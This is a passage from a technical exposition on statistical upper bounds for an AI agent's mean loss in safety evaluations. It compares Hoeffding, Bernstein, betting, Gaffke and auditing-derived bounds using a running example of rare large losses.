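Both sides equal 1 at x = 0. The left side has slope −e^(−x), and the right side has slope −1 + x. Since e^(−x) is at least 1 − x, the left side's slope is never greater than the right side's, so the left side stays at or below the right side for x ≥ 0.

Let X be the loss of one run, and let β be any positive number. Putting βX in place of x and taking the average over all possible losses gives

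average of e^(−βX) ≤ 1 − βμ + β²v/2 ≤ e^(−βμ + β²v/2)

where the second step uses the fact that 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y. For n independent runs with total loss S, the averages multiply, so the average of e^(−βS) is at most e^(−nβμ + nβ²v/2).

Suppose the sample average falls short of the true mean by at least a. Then nμ − S − na is zero or more, and e^(β(nμ − S − na)) is at least 1. The probability of this event cannot exceed the average of that exponential, which gives

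probability that μ − x̄ ≥ a ≤ e^(−nβa + nβ²v/2)

The right-hand side is smallest when β = a/v, where it equals e^(−na²/(2v)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for a gives the allowance √(2v ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof works for heavy tails because of the minus sign in e^(−βX). An enormous loss makes this expression almost zero, and a loss ten times larger barely changes it. A proof about averages that are too high would use e^(βX) instead, which a single extreme loss can make extremely large.

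In the running example, v is 500.02, so with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05 the allowance is √(2 × 500.02 × 2.996/1,000) = 1.73. The bound is 1.75 for the clean sample and 2.75 for the one-disaster sample, both above the true mean loss of 0.5195. The bound never fails for this agent, because the allowance alone exceeds the true mean.

Much of this caution is unavoidable. An agent could cause a loss of about 409 in 0.3% of its runs and no harm in the rest. The second moment of its loss would also be 500, its mean loss would be 1.22, and it would have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without harm. Any fixed formula that is valid for all agents with this second moment must therefore give a bound of at least 1.22 after 1,000 harmless runs. Maurer's inequality gives 1.73.

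A sharper formula closes this gap. Pinelis (2015), in *Optimal binomial, Poisson, and normal left-tail domination*, traces the inequality to his earlier work with Utev, which also contains a stronger version. With r = x̄/μ, the probability of an average as low as x̄ or lower is at most

exp(−(nμ²/v) × (1 − r + r ln r))

The upper bound is the value of μ above x̄ at which this expression equals δ, which a computer can find easily. For 1,000 harmless runs it is 1.22, the smallest value any valid formula can give. For the clean sample it is 1.28, and for the one-disaster sample it is 2.54. Pinelis also shows that the runs need not be independent, provided that, whatever happened in earlier runs, the expected loss of the next run is at least μ and the expected square of that loss is at most v.

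### Comparison with Chebyshev and Cantelli

The best-known inequality for this purpose is Chebyshev's. It implies that the sample average differs from the true mean by σ/√(nδ) or more, in either direction, with probability at most δ. Cantelli's inequality is the one-sided version. It gives the upper bound

U = x̄ + σ × √((1 − δ)/(δn))

Both inequalities require a known limit on the variance but allow negative losses. The table compares the 95% bounds they give on the mean loss, which is 0.5195.

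| Method | Known quantity | Clean sample | One-disaster sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli | Variance of 499.75 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Maurer | Second moment of 500.02 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Pinelis | Second moment of 500.02 | 1.28 | 2.54 |

The difference grows quickly when the evaluator wants more certainty. At a failure probability δ of 0.1%, the allowance from Cantelli's inequality is 22.3, while Maurer's is only 2.6. Cantelli's allowance grows roughly with √(1/δ) and Maurer's with √(ln(1/δ)), as it would for normally distributed data. Statisticians call an error that grows at this slower rate sub-Gaussian.

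### Large errors go upward

Cantelli's inequality gives a much larger allowance because it covers variables that can fall far below their mean, which a loss cannot do. Compared with a run whose loss equals the mean μ, a harmless run lowers the average of n runs by only μ/n, so the average can be much too low only if many runs have smaller losses than usual. A single disaster can raise the average by any amount. Oliveira (2013) relies on the same asymmetry to study regression methods in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, and notes that sums of non-negative variables have sub-Gaussian lower tails under weak assumptions.

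In the running example, the average can be at most 0.5195 below the true mean, because it cannot be negative, but it can easily be much too high. About 9% of evaluations contain at least two losses of 1,000, which makes the average nearly four times the true mean or more. About 1.4% contain at least three, which makes it nearly six times the true mean or more.

The contrast can be greater for other agents with the same second moment. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 22,361 once in a million runs and otherwise does no harm, so its mean loss is 0.022. About one evaluation in 1,000 contains such a run, and the average is then at least 22.4, or 1,000 times the true mean. This error is almost exactly as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows at a failure probability of 0.1%. Lugosi and Mendelson describe Chebyshev's inequality as essentially the best guarantee for the plain average when only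 the variance is known, but they are considering errors in both directions.

In a safety evaluation, an average that is too high raises the upper bound and may keep a harmless agent out of use, but it does not make a dangerous agent look safe. The plain average therefore gives a valid upper bound when v is known. More elaborate estimators can make the bound less excessive after a rare disaster, but the bound is valid without them.

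### Estimating the second moment from the same runs

An evaluator who has no outside value for v and uses the sample's average squared loss instead can get a bound far below the true mean loss. In the clean sample, the average squared loss is 0.02, while the true value is 500.02. The allowance therefore shrinks from 1.73 to 0.011, and the bound becomes 0.031, about one-seventeenth of the true mean loss. In the one-disaster sample, the average squared loss is 1,000.02, twice the true value, and the bound is 3.47.

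With this substitution, the bound has the same 39.4% coverage as the normal bound, for the same reason. Raising the multiple of the standard error would not be a practical fix, because in the clean sample the true mean lies 113 standard errors above the sample average and the normal bound allows for only 1.645.

A confidence bound on the estimated second moment also requires another assumption. The second moment is the mean of a non-negative quantity, the squared loss, so the theorem of Bahadur and Savage applies to it too. An upper bound on v requires a limit on the average fourth power of the loss, an upper bound on that average requires a limit on the average eighth power, and so on. A kurtosis limit ends this chain at the fourth power. A cap on the loss ends it immediately, because it limits every power of the loss.

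Hammouda and colleagues point out that the data can still support a lower bound on the variance. An observed loss of 1,000 is evidence that the variance is large, but the absence of such a loss is not comparably strong evidence that it is small.

To measure how serious the problem is, Hammouda and colleagues define an effective sample size, nα, where α is roughly the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to appear in the test. Formally, α is the largest γ for which at least a share γ of the variance comes from values whose squared distance from the mean is at most σ²nγ/ln(1/δ). The shortest interval that is valid when the variance is unknown has a length proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)).

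In the running example with 1,000 runs, α is only 0.0005, so the effective sample size is about half a run. At about 6,000 runs, when the expected number of losses of size 1,000 reaches three, α jumps to 1. Hammouda and colleagues prove that no method can learn α from the data, so the evaluator must supply a lower limit for it in advance. An evaluator who calculated α from the clean sample would get 1 and conclude that all 1,000 runs were informative about the variance.

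## Empirical Bernstein bounds for losses with a known maximum

Suppose that the loss of 1,000 in the running example is a hard limit, perhaps because the agent can spend at most $1,000 in a run. The cap B is then 1,000, and the evaluator needs no other assumption about the tail. Methods based on a cap differ widely in how much they allow for large losses that the test may have missed. For the clean sample, their 95% bounds range from about 3 to 39.

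### From Hoeffding's bound to Bernstein's

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 uses only the cap and the sample average:

U = x̄ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 1,000 × √(2.996/2,000) = 38.7. The bound is 39.72 for the one-disaster sample and 38.72 for the clean sample, which is about 75 times the true mean loss of 0.5195. The allowance is large because it must hold for the most variable agent the cap permits, which has a loss of 1,000 in half its runs and no loss in the other half. That agent's standard deviation is 500, compared with 22.4 in the running example.

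Bernstein's bound is much lower, but it requires the true standard deviation σ. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in this form, which they derive from a closely related inequality of Bennett's:

U = x̄ + σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n)

The term with σ accounts for ordinary variation between runs and looks like the normal error bar, with a multiple of 2.45 instead of 1.645. The term with B accounts for the possibility that a few extreme runs dominate the average, which would make the normal curve a poor approximation. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters less as the test grows. In the running example the two terms are 1.73 and 1.00, and the bound is 2.75 for the clean sample and 3.75 for the one-disaster sample.

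An evaluator who knew the second moment would not need the last term, because Maurer's inequality gives 1.75 for the clean sample without a cap. The evaluator needs the cap when estimating the variance from the same runs.

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds are also looser than their assumptions require. Their proofs bound the probability of a large error by the average of an exponential function, which is often much larger than the probability itself. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) replaces the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, following work by Bentkus. The paper compares the three methods on yes/no data with a true rate of 25%, using 300 trials and samples of up to 3,000. The allowed failure rate was 5%, but on average Hoeffding's bound failed in 0.2% of cases, Bernstein's in 0.6% and Bentkus's in 1.4%.

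### Estimating the variance safely

With the sample standard deviation s in place of σ, Bernstein's formula gives 1.03 for the clean sample. This is above the true mean loss, but the method is not valid for every agent with the same cap. An agent that has a loss of 1,000 in 0.11% of its runs and otherwise does no harm has a mean loss of 1.1 and a 33% chance of completing 1,000 runs without harm. If it does, the formula gives 0.9986, which is below the mean, so the formula's coverage for this agent is at most 67%.

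Maurer and Pontil instead use an upper bound on σ. They allow a failure probability of δ/2 for each of two inequalities. With L = ln(2/δ), which is 3.69 for a 95% bound, these are

μ ≤ x̄ + σ√(2L/n) + BL/(3n)

σ ≤ s + B√(2L/(n − 1))

Putting the limit on σ into the inequality for the mean, and rounding up slightly, gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

U = x̄ + s√(2L/n) + 7BL/(3(n − 1))

At least one of the two inequalities fails with probability at most δ. The factor 7/3 is the sum of 1/3, from the cap term in Bernstein's inequality, and 2, from the uncertainty about σ.

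Maurer's inequality, applied to the squared loss, shows most simply how a cap leads to such a limit. With a cap, the average fourth power of the loss is at most B²v. If v̂ is the average squared loss in the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2

v ≤ v̂ + B√(2vL/n)

Solving this quadratic inequality in √v gives √v ≤ √v̂ + B√(2L/n). Maurer and Pontil prove almost the same bound for the standard deviation, with n − 1 in place of n.

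In the clean sample, s is 0.14, but the upper limit on σ is 86. The empirical Bernstein bound is therefore

0.02 + 0.012 + 8.62 = 8.65

Nearly all of it comes from the term for the cap. For the one-disaster sample, the average contributes 1.02, the standard deviation term 2.72 and the cap term 8.62, for a total of 12.35. The disaster raises the first two but not the cap term, which depends only on the cap, the number of runs and δ.

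This constant term protects coverage when a sample misses the extreme losses. As with a known second moment, some of this caution is unavoidable. An agent whose only harm is a loss of 1,000 in just under 0.3% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without harm, so a valid 95% method based on the cap alone must report at least

B(1 − δ^(1/n)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 2.99

after 1,000 harmless runs. This is the cap multiplied by the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures, and it is close to B ln(1/δ)/n. Maurer and Pontil's formula gives 8.62, nearly three times as much.

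With fewer than about ten runs, the same term pushes the bound above the cap, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. Even if all losses are equal and s is zero, Hoeffding's bound is lower until the test has about 50 runs.

In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) trace part of the excess to the limit on σ, which assumes the worst case for how much the sample variance can fluctuate. They estimate this fluctuation from the data instead and get substantially tighter limits in their simulations. In the running example, though, the fluctuation is close to the worst case because almost all of the variance comes from losses at the cap.

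### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found a way to avoid much of this excess. To check whether the mean loss could be as high as some candidate value m, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each run that the loss will be below m. If the stake is λ, a run with loss X multiplies the gambler's wealth by

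1 + λ(m − X)

The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the run and may base it on the results of earlier runs. The stake can be at most 1/(B − m), so that even a loss equal to the cap cannot make the wealth negative.

If the true mean loss is m, then m − X is zero on average, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 under any strategy. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of results, then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The evaluator therefore rejects m if the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 95% bound.

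In principle, the evaluator plays a separate game for every candidate mean m, using the same runs. The upper bound is the highest candidate that the evaluator has not rejected. It falls below the true mean loss only if the evaluator has rejected the true value, which happens with probability at most δ.

If m = 10 and the stake is three-quarters of the maximum stake, each harmless run multiplies the wealth by 1.0076. The wealth reaches 20 after 397 harmless runs, and the evaluator rejects a mean loss of 10. A loss of 1,000 on any of those runs would reduce the gambler's wealth at that point by 75%. When m is the true mean loss of 0.5195, the same stake increases the wealth only to 1.48 after 1,000 harmless runs, far below the 20 needed for rejection.

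A gambler who always stakes the maximum multiplies the wealth by 1 + m/(B − m) = B/(B − m) in every harmless run. After n harmless runs, the wealth reaches 1/δ when

(B/(B − m))^n = 1/δ, so m = B(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ B ln(1/δ)/n

This is the smallest value any valid method can give, 2.99 in the running example. However, the strategy is risky because a single loss of 1,000 leaves the gambler with nothing to bet for the rest of the test.

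Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the stake grow when the losses so far have varied little, but limit it to a fixed fraction of the maximum stake, such as one-half or three-quarters. With a limit of three-quarters, the one-sided bound after n = 1,000 nearly harmless runs is close to B ln(1/δ)/(0.75n). For the clean sample, it is about 4.0, less than half the Maurer-Pontil bound.

For the one-disaster sample, the bound depends on when the disaster happens. If the loss of 1,000 comes in run 500, the stake has already reached its limit and the bound is about 5.9. If it comes in the first run, the gambler has staked only about 17% of that limit and the bound is about 4.4. For independent runs, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest shuffling the data many times and averaging the gambler's wealth, which makes the result depend much less on the order.

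They also give an empirical Bernstein bound that an evaluator can compute directly from a formula, without testing each candidate. With the same limit on the stakes, the bound is about 4.1 for the clean sample and 5.9 for the one-disaster sample when the disaster occurs in run 500. In their simulations, this formula produced much narrower intervals than Maurer and Pontil's. The betting intervals were narrower still when the data were lopsided and had low variance, but they had little advantage for yes/no data with a rate of 50%.

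Some of the difference remains however large the sample is. For a two-sided 95% interval, the half-width approaches 2.96σ/√n with Maurer and Pontil's formula, 2.72σ/√n with Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's, and 1.96σ/√n with the normal approximation. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that a better division of the failure probability between the two inequalities would close the gap between the first two figures in very large samples.

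Betting bounds also allow the evaluator to stop early, because Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's wealth throughout the test. A betting strategy designed for this purpose gives a bound that is valid whenever the evaluator stops. The runs need not be independent, as long as the expected loss of the next run is the same whatever the earlier results.

### Newer betting and closed-form bounds

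If the evaluator has fixed the number of runs n, the gambler needs a wealth of 1/δ only at the end. *STaR-Bets* (2025) chooses each stake to aim for that final wealth and proves that the resulting intervals have the optimal width when n is much larger than ln(1/δ). With fewer runs, even the best interval covers nearly the whole range from zero to the cap for some distributions.

*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that holds at every sample size simultaneously, so evaluators can monitor results continuously. The interval is centered on the ordinary sample average. If the mean loss drifts during the test, the interval remains valid as a bound on the average of the changing means. In the paper's experiments, the formula gave wider intervals than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's directly computed version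 for continuous monitoring until there were roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, and narrower ones after that.

Rare disasters are an unfavorable case for this newer formula. Let d be the distance between a loss and the mean, divided by the cap. With a known variance, the limiting width depends on the average of d²/2, while Chugg and Ramdas's depends on the average of −ln(1 − d) − d. The two expressions are almost equal for small d, but the second grows without limit as d approaches 1. In the running example, a loss of 1,000 has a d of 0.9995, which makes the limiting width about 3.6 times the width with a known variance.

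### Anderson's bound and its successors

Hoeffding's formula summarizes a sample by its average, and Maurer and Pontil's by its average and standard deviation. T. W. Anderson's 1969 bound uses every observed loss. A common version relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of runs with losses up to a given level exceeds the true share by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for all levels at once. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this limit is 3.9 percentage points.

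The evaluator then finds the worst distribution consistent with this limit, which is the sample with the smallest 3.9% of losses raised to the cap. Anderson's upper bound is the mean of this altered sample. It is never higher than Hoeffding's bound and is lower if the smallest losses are well above zero. In the running example those losses are all zero, so raising them to 1,000 adds 38.7 to the mean, exactly as much as Hoeffding's formula adds. The same will happen in most evaluations where harm is rare.

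A family of bounds published in 2021 was the first to improve on Anderson's while keeping guaranteed coverage. One member of the family is at least as tight as Anderson's bound for every sample, and in simulations it was substantially tighter for many distributions. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) build on that work in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*. They start from any rule that ranks possible samples, for example by their averages, and define the best valid bound that is consistent with the ranking.

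Their paper deals with lower bounds, but the same idea works for upper ones. For a given way of ranking samples, some loss distributions within the cap have a probability above δ of producing a sample ranked no higher than the observed one. The best upper bound is the highest mean loss among those distributions. Suppose an agent has a loss of 0.02 in almost every run and a loss of 1,000 in just under 0.3% of them. Its mean loss is 3.01, and it has a 5% chance of producing an average as low as that of the clean sample. No valid method that ranks samples by their average can therefore give a bound below about 3.01 for the clean sample. Hoeffding's bound, which ranks samples by their average, is 13 times as high.

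Phan and Learned-Miller's program for computing such bounds can be slow and requires a known maximum. For losses without a cap, they give a formula for the best lower bound based on the average alone. For the one-disaster sample, this formula gives 0.052, hardly more than the 0.051 from Markov's inequality.

An older proposal by Norbert Gaffke has turned out to be the most useful successor to Anderson's bound. The evaluator adds one imaginary run with a loss equal to the cap, then gives all n + 1 runs random weights, with every set of weights that sums to 1 equally likely, and computes the weighted average loss. The evaluator repeats this with many random sets of weights and uses the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper bound. The procedure resembles the bootstrap, except that every weighted average includes the imaginary run's loss of 1,000, even if the test never produced a loss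 that large.

In the clean sample, the weight of the imaginary run has a 95th percentile of 0.00299, so that run contributes about 2.99. The 20 losses of 1 contribute 0.02, which brings the bound to 3.01. In the one-disaster sample, two runs have a loss of 1,000, one observed and one imaginary, and the bound is 4.75. For yes/no scores, the procedure gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Gaffke published the underlying test in 2005 without proving it valid. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) conjectured that the interval had guaranteed coverage, and Vlassis and Thomas proved this in 2026. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that for independent runs Gaffke's test is never weaker than betting with a fixed stake, even when the best stake is chosen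 in hindsight. It also proves that in large samples the interval is as narrow as the normal approximation's, though a slightly better test exists for small samples. The proof of coverage requires independent runs, so betting remains the safer choice if earlier runs can affect later ones.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) computes the exact coverage of these methods' two-sided 95% intervals in small samples, for 3,321 distributions. The losses can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives each method's average interval width, where 1 is the whole range, and its lowest coverage for any of the distributions.

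| Interval | Width, 10 runs | Width, 30 runs | Lowest coverage, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.472 | 0.268 | 95.4% |
| Betting | 0.592 | 0.323 | 94.6% |
| Anderson | 0.648 | 0.426 | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.728 | 0.470 | 99.1% |
| Maurer and Pontil | 1.000 | 0.847 | 100% |
| Student's t | 0.451 | 0.251 | 31.4% |

Betting's 94.6% coverage is slightly below target only because Abraham approximated it by averaging over random orders and using a grid of candidate means. Student's t, the small-sample version of the normal approximation, gives intervals about 5% narrower than Gaffke's, but its coverage is only 31% for some distributions.

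*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) describes Gaffke's interval as the "previous empirical state of the art" and proposes a betting strategy modeled on the ideal one for normally distributed data. Abraham's comparison did not include this strategy.

The next table applies the main methods to the running example, with the disaster in run 500 for the betting bound.

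| Method | What the evaluator must know | Clean sample | One-disaster sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Cap | 38.72 | 39.72 |
| Anderson | Cap | 38.72 | 39.72 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Cap | 8.65 | 12.35 |
| Betting | Cap | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Gaffke | Cap | 3.01 | 4.75 |
| Bernstein | Cap and variance | 2.75 | 3.75 |

None of these bounds can fail in the running example, because each is above the true mean loss of 0.5195 even when all 1,000 runs are harmless. Better methods have removed most of the avoidable excess in the bounds, but the lowest bound based on the cap alone is still nearly six times the true mean. Lowering it further for a sample with no harmful runs would require more runs or a stronger assumption about the tail.

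### When the cap is wrong

If the cap is too high, the bounds remain valid but are looser. Suppose the agent never causes a loss above 1,000, but the evaluator cannot rule out a loss of 10,000 and so must use that as the cap. For the clean sample, Gaffke's bound then rises from 3.01 to 29.9, Maurer and Pontil's from 8.65 to 86.2, and Hoeffding's from 38.7 to 387. When nearly all runs are harmless, getting back to the original bound takes about ten times as many runs with Gaffke's method and 100 times as many with Hoeffding's.

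A cap that is too low is more dangerous because it can greatly reduce coverage without any sign in the data. With an assumed cap of 100, Gaffke's bound for the clean sample is 0.32 and the betting bound is 0.42, both below the true mean loss. Gaffke's bound fails in essentially every evaluation that contains no loss of 1,000, so its coverage is at most 39%, the same as for the normal approximation.

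Maurer and Pontil's bound is 0.89 in this case, which still covers the true mean, but only because the bound happens to be loose. The bound for the clean sample would be too low if the assumed cap were below about 57. With a sharper method, a smaller error in the cap can make the bound too low, so an evaluator who switches from Hoeffding's bound to Gaffke's has more reason to check where the cap came from.

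In the other 39% of evaluations, a loss of 1,000 appears, and the evaluator can see that the assumed cap was wrong. The evaluator can then raise the cap and recalculate, but this does not restore the 95% guarantee, because the cap stays at 100 and the bound is too low in the 61% of evaluations with no such loss.

Basing the cap on the largest observed loss has the same flaw. The largest loss in the clean sample is 1, and with a cap of 1, Gaffke's method gives the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.029, about one-eighteenth of the true mean loss. A cap of ten times the largest observed loss raises the bound only to 0.05.

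An evaluator who cannot justify a cap on the losses can clip them, counting every loss above a chosen level as equal to that level. The bound then holds for the mean of the clipped losses. In the running example, clipping at 100 gives a mean of 0.0695, well below Gaffke's bound of 0.32 for the clean sample. The remaining 0.45 of the mean loss, or 87%, comes from the part of each disaster above 100, which the bound on the clipped losses does not limit.

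## Counting losses above a threshold

An evaluator who accepts a cap can also bound the mean loss using only the Clopper-Pearson bound for yes/no scores. The crudest way treats every harmful run as a loss at the cap. In the clean sample, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 2.9%, so the upper bound on the mean loss is 0.029 × 1,000 = 29. This bound is high mostly because it counts 20 losses of 1 as losses of 1,000, which the evaluator can avoid by sorting the losses by size first.

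### Severity bands

Before the test, the evaluator divides the possible losses into bands, such as losses up to 1 and losses from just above 1 to 1,000. The number of runs in a band follows a binomial distribution, however the losses are spread within it, so the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound on the band's probability. The evaluator multiplies each of these bounds by the top of its band and adds the results:

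U = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + … + b_m U_m

Here b_i is the highest loss in band i, U_i is the upper bound on the band's probability and m is the number of bands. Each U_i fails with probability δ/m, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, even though the counts depend on one another. If none fails, U is at least the mean loss, because no loss exceeds the top of its band.

With two bands and δ = 0.05, the limit on each band's probability has a failure probability of 0.025. The clean sample has no runs in the upper band, so that band's probability is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000) = 0.00368, which adds 3.68 to the bound. The 20 losses of 1 add 0.03, for a total of 3.71. In the one-disaster sample, one run falls in the upper band, which raises the limit on that band's probability to 0.00556 and the total to 5.59.

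Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound is 8.65 for the clean sample and 12.35 for the one-disaster sample. Its term for the cap B is about 7/3 × B ln(2/δ)/n, while an empty upper band adds about B ln(2/δ)/n to the band method's bound. Most of the difference allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. The band method doesn't estimate a standard deviation, because the only unknown in a binomial count is the probability.

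Dividing δ equally makes the bound looser than necessary when one band accounts for most of the total. If the evaluator assigns 0.049 to the upper band and 0.001 to the lower one, the bounds fall to 3.05 and 4.80. The evaluator must choose both the bands and the division of δ before seeing the results.

Badly placed bands can give a much looser bound than empirical Bernstein. Suppose the 20 harmful runs in the clean sample had losses of 2 instead of 1. They would all fall in the upper band and each count as 1,000, and the bound would be 30.7, compared with 8.68 from Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein formula. Using four bands, with tops at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, lowers the bound to 5.1, even though each band gets a smaller share of δ.

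Rounding each loss up to the top of its band also causes an error that more runs do not remove. If losses are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000, their average is 550, but a single band covering that range counts each as 1,000. The empirical Bernstein bound approaches the true mean with more runs, so it eventually falls below the bound from banding.

Some evaluations record only the band of each loss, such as "minor" or "serious". The evaluator can replace each loss with the top of its band and apply Gaffke's method to the rounded losses. This uses all of δ at once. In the running example, the rounding changes nothing, so the bounds are still 3.01 and 4.75. Abraham provides Python and R packages that compute Gaffke's two-sided interval from the counts in less than a millisecond, whatever the number of runs. The upper end of a 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound.

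### The same problem in auditing

Auditors have worked on rare, large errors since the 1950s. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, part of a 1988 report by the US National Research Council, describes accounts in which most entries are correct and a few are badly wrong. In 55 sets of accounts receivable, which list what customers owe a firm, the median error rate was 2.4%. At that rate, a sample of 100 entries contains only two or three errors on average.

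The report includes simulations by Frost and Tamura of the normal approximation in this setting. All errors were overstatements, with sizes drawn from an exponential distribution. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval should fall below the true total error in 2.5% of samples, but it fell below much more often. The failure rate depended almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the sample. With one expected error, it was 48.5% for 100 entries with a 1% error rate and 48.3% for 50 entries with a 2% error rate.

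| Expected errors in the sample | Upper limits below the true error (target 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |

An exponential distribution has a fairly light tail, so these failures happen mainly because errors are rare. The running example is harder, since the expected number of losses of 1,000 is only 0.5.

Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented an alternative in 1963. The auditor samples individual dollars of book value instead of entries, so an entry of $10,000 is 100 times as likely to come up as an entry of $100. For each sampled dollar, the auditor records the "taint", the fraction by which its entry is overstated. The method assumes that no overstatement exceeds the book value, so a taint is between 0 and 1. When each task puts a known sum at risk, an AI evaluator could likewise sample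 tasks in proportion to that sum and record the fraction lost.

The Stringer bound on the average taint is

U = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + (p₂ − p₁)z₂ + …

where p_j is the Clopper-Pearson bound for j errors and z₁, z₂, … are the observed taints, from largest to smallest. The first term allows for complete overstatements that the sample missed, and each observed error then raises the bound in proportion to its size. With 100 sampled dollars and no errors, the 95% bound is 2.95%. One error with a taint of 25% raises it to 3.38%. If the losses in the running example are divided by 1,000 to give taints, and the result is multiplied by 1,000, the Stringer bound is 3.02 for the clean sample and 4.76 for the one-disaster sample.

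According to the 1988 report, many simulations found that the Stringer bound's coverage was at least the stated level and often well above it, but nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula. Excess caution is a problem for auditors too, because they may demand corrections to books that are accurate enough. In *Modified Stringer bounds*, Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) describe their earlier proof that the bound is conservative in large samples when δ is at most one-half.

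*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) listed the Stringer bound and Gaffke's bound as methods that worked well but lacked proofs. At the time, the Stringer bound's coverage for small samples was unknown at the usual confidence levels. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) have since proved that Gaffke's bound is valid, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. The two bounds differ by only about 0.01 in the running example, so an evaluator loses little by choosing Gaffke's for its guarantee.

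Pap and van Zuijlen recommend "all or nothing", another method with guaranteed coverage. The auditor turns each taint into a complete error with probability equal to the taint, and into no error otherwise. This leaves the mean unchanged and produces yes/no data, for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is exact. In the clean sample, each loss of 1 has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a loss of 1,000. There is a 98% chance that none does, and the bound is then 2.99.

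They argue for the method because its coverage approaches 95% in large samples, while the Stringer bound's may stay higher. But the method's bounds can still be higher than Stringer's. If all 1,000 runs had a loss of 500, the Stringer bound would be 501.5, but the all-or-nothing bound would typically be about 526, because the method replaces identical losses with random all-or-nothing values. This randomness also means that two evaluators can get different bounds from the same data.

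The auditing method closest to severity bands is the multinomial bound, which Fienberg, Neter and Leitch proposed in 1977. They sorted taints into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents per dollar, and considered every set of class probabilities under which a result no more extreme than the observed one had a probability of at least δ. The upper bound is the highest mean taint that any of these sets gives. It was considerably tighter than the Stringer bound, but the computation grew so quickly with the number of errors that they stopped at seven on a large IBM computer.

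Phan and Learned-Miller trace their approach, which ranks possible samples, to this work. A ranking that lowers the bound for one sample can raise it for another. Learned-Miller and Bissias (2025), in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean*, prove that no valid bound is best for every sample, except in trivial cases. Their theorem concerns lower bounds on losses with known possible values, but reversing the scale extends it to upper bounds.

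Auditors also tried to get smaller bounds from past experience. For 100 sampled dollars without an error, a Bayesian method by Cox and Snell gives a bound of 1.2%, compared with 2.95% from the binomial formula. That calculation assumes in advance that the error rate is around 10% and the average taint around 40%. In simulations, the method's reliability depended on such assumptions, even with 500 sampled dollars. A developer might be able to justify them with long records of similar agents, but not with the clean sample.

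### Bounds on quantiles

All of these bounds on the mean need a cap on losses because they multiply each band's probability by the band's upper limit. A bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold doesn't need a cap. If the evaluator chooses a threshold of 1 before the test, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a larger loss is 0.30% for the clean sample and 0.47% for the one-disaster sample. Both bounds hold whether the largest possible loss is 1,000 or 1 billion.

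The evaluator can also use the largest observed loss, M, as the threshold, even though it is known only after the test. Let p = 1 − δ^(1/n), and let q be the (1 − p) quantile of the loss, which is the smallest value that at least a share 1 − p of runs do not exceed. More than a share p of future runs can exceed M only if M is below q, which means that all n test runs had losses below q. A single run has a loss below q with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of this happening in every run is at most

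(1 − p)^n = δ

For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, p is 0.00299. So, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of future runs under the same conditions will have a loss above the largest one in the test. This bound holds for every loss distribution, including those with an infinite mean. In the clean sample, the largest loss is 1, and the true share of larger losses is 0.05%.

Bounds on less extreme quantiles rely less on a single observation. At least 1% of runs have losses at or above the 99% quantile, so a test of 1,000 runs has at most a 2.9% chance of containing four or fewer such runs. The fifth-largest loss is therefore a valid 95% upper bound on the 99% quantile. In both samples that loss is 1, which is also the true quantile.

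More extreme quantiles need more runs. It takes 5,990 runs to show that at most one run in 2,000 exceeds the largest observed loss. In the running example, a test of that size would have a 95% chance of containing at least one loss of 1,000.

### The average of the worst cases

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, measures how bad the worst runs are. At level β, it is the average loss in the worst share 1 − β of runs:

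CVaR = (1/(1 − β)) × ∫ Q(u) du, from u = β to u = 1

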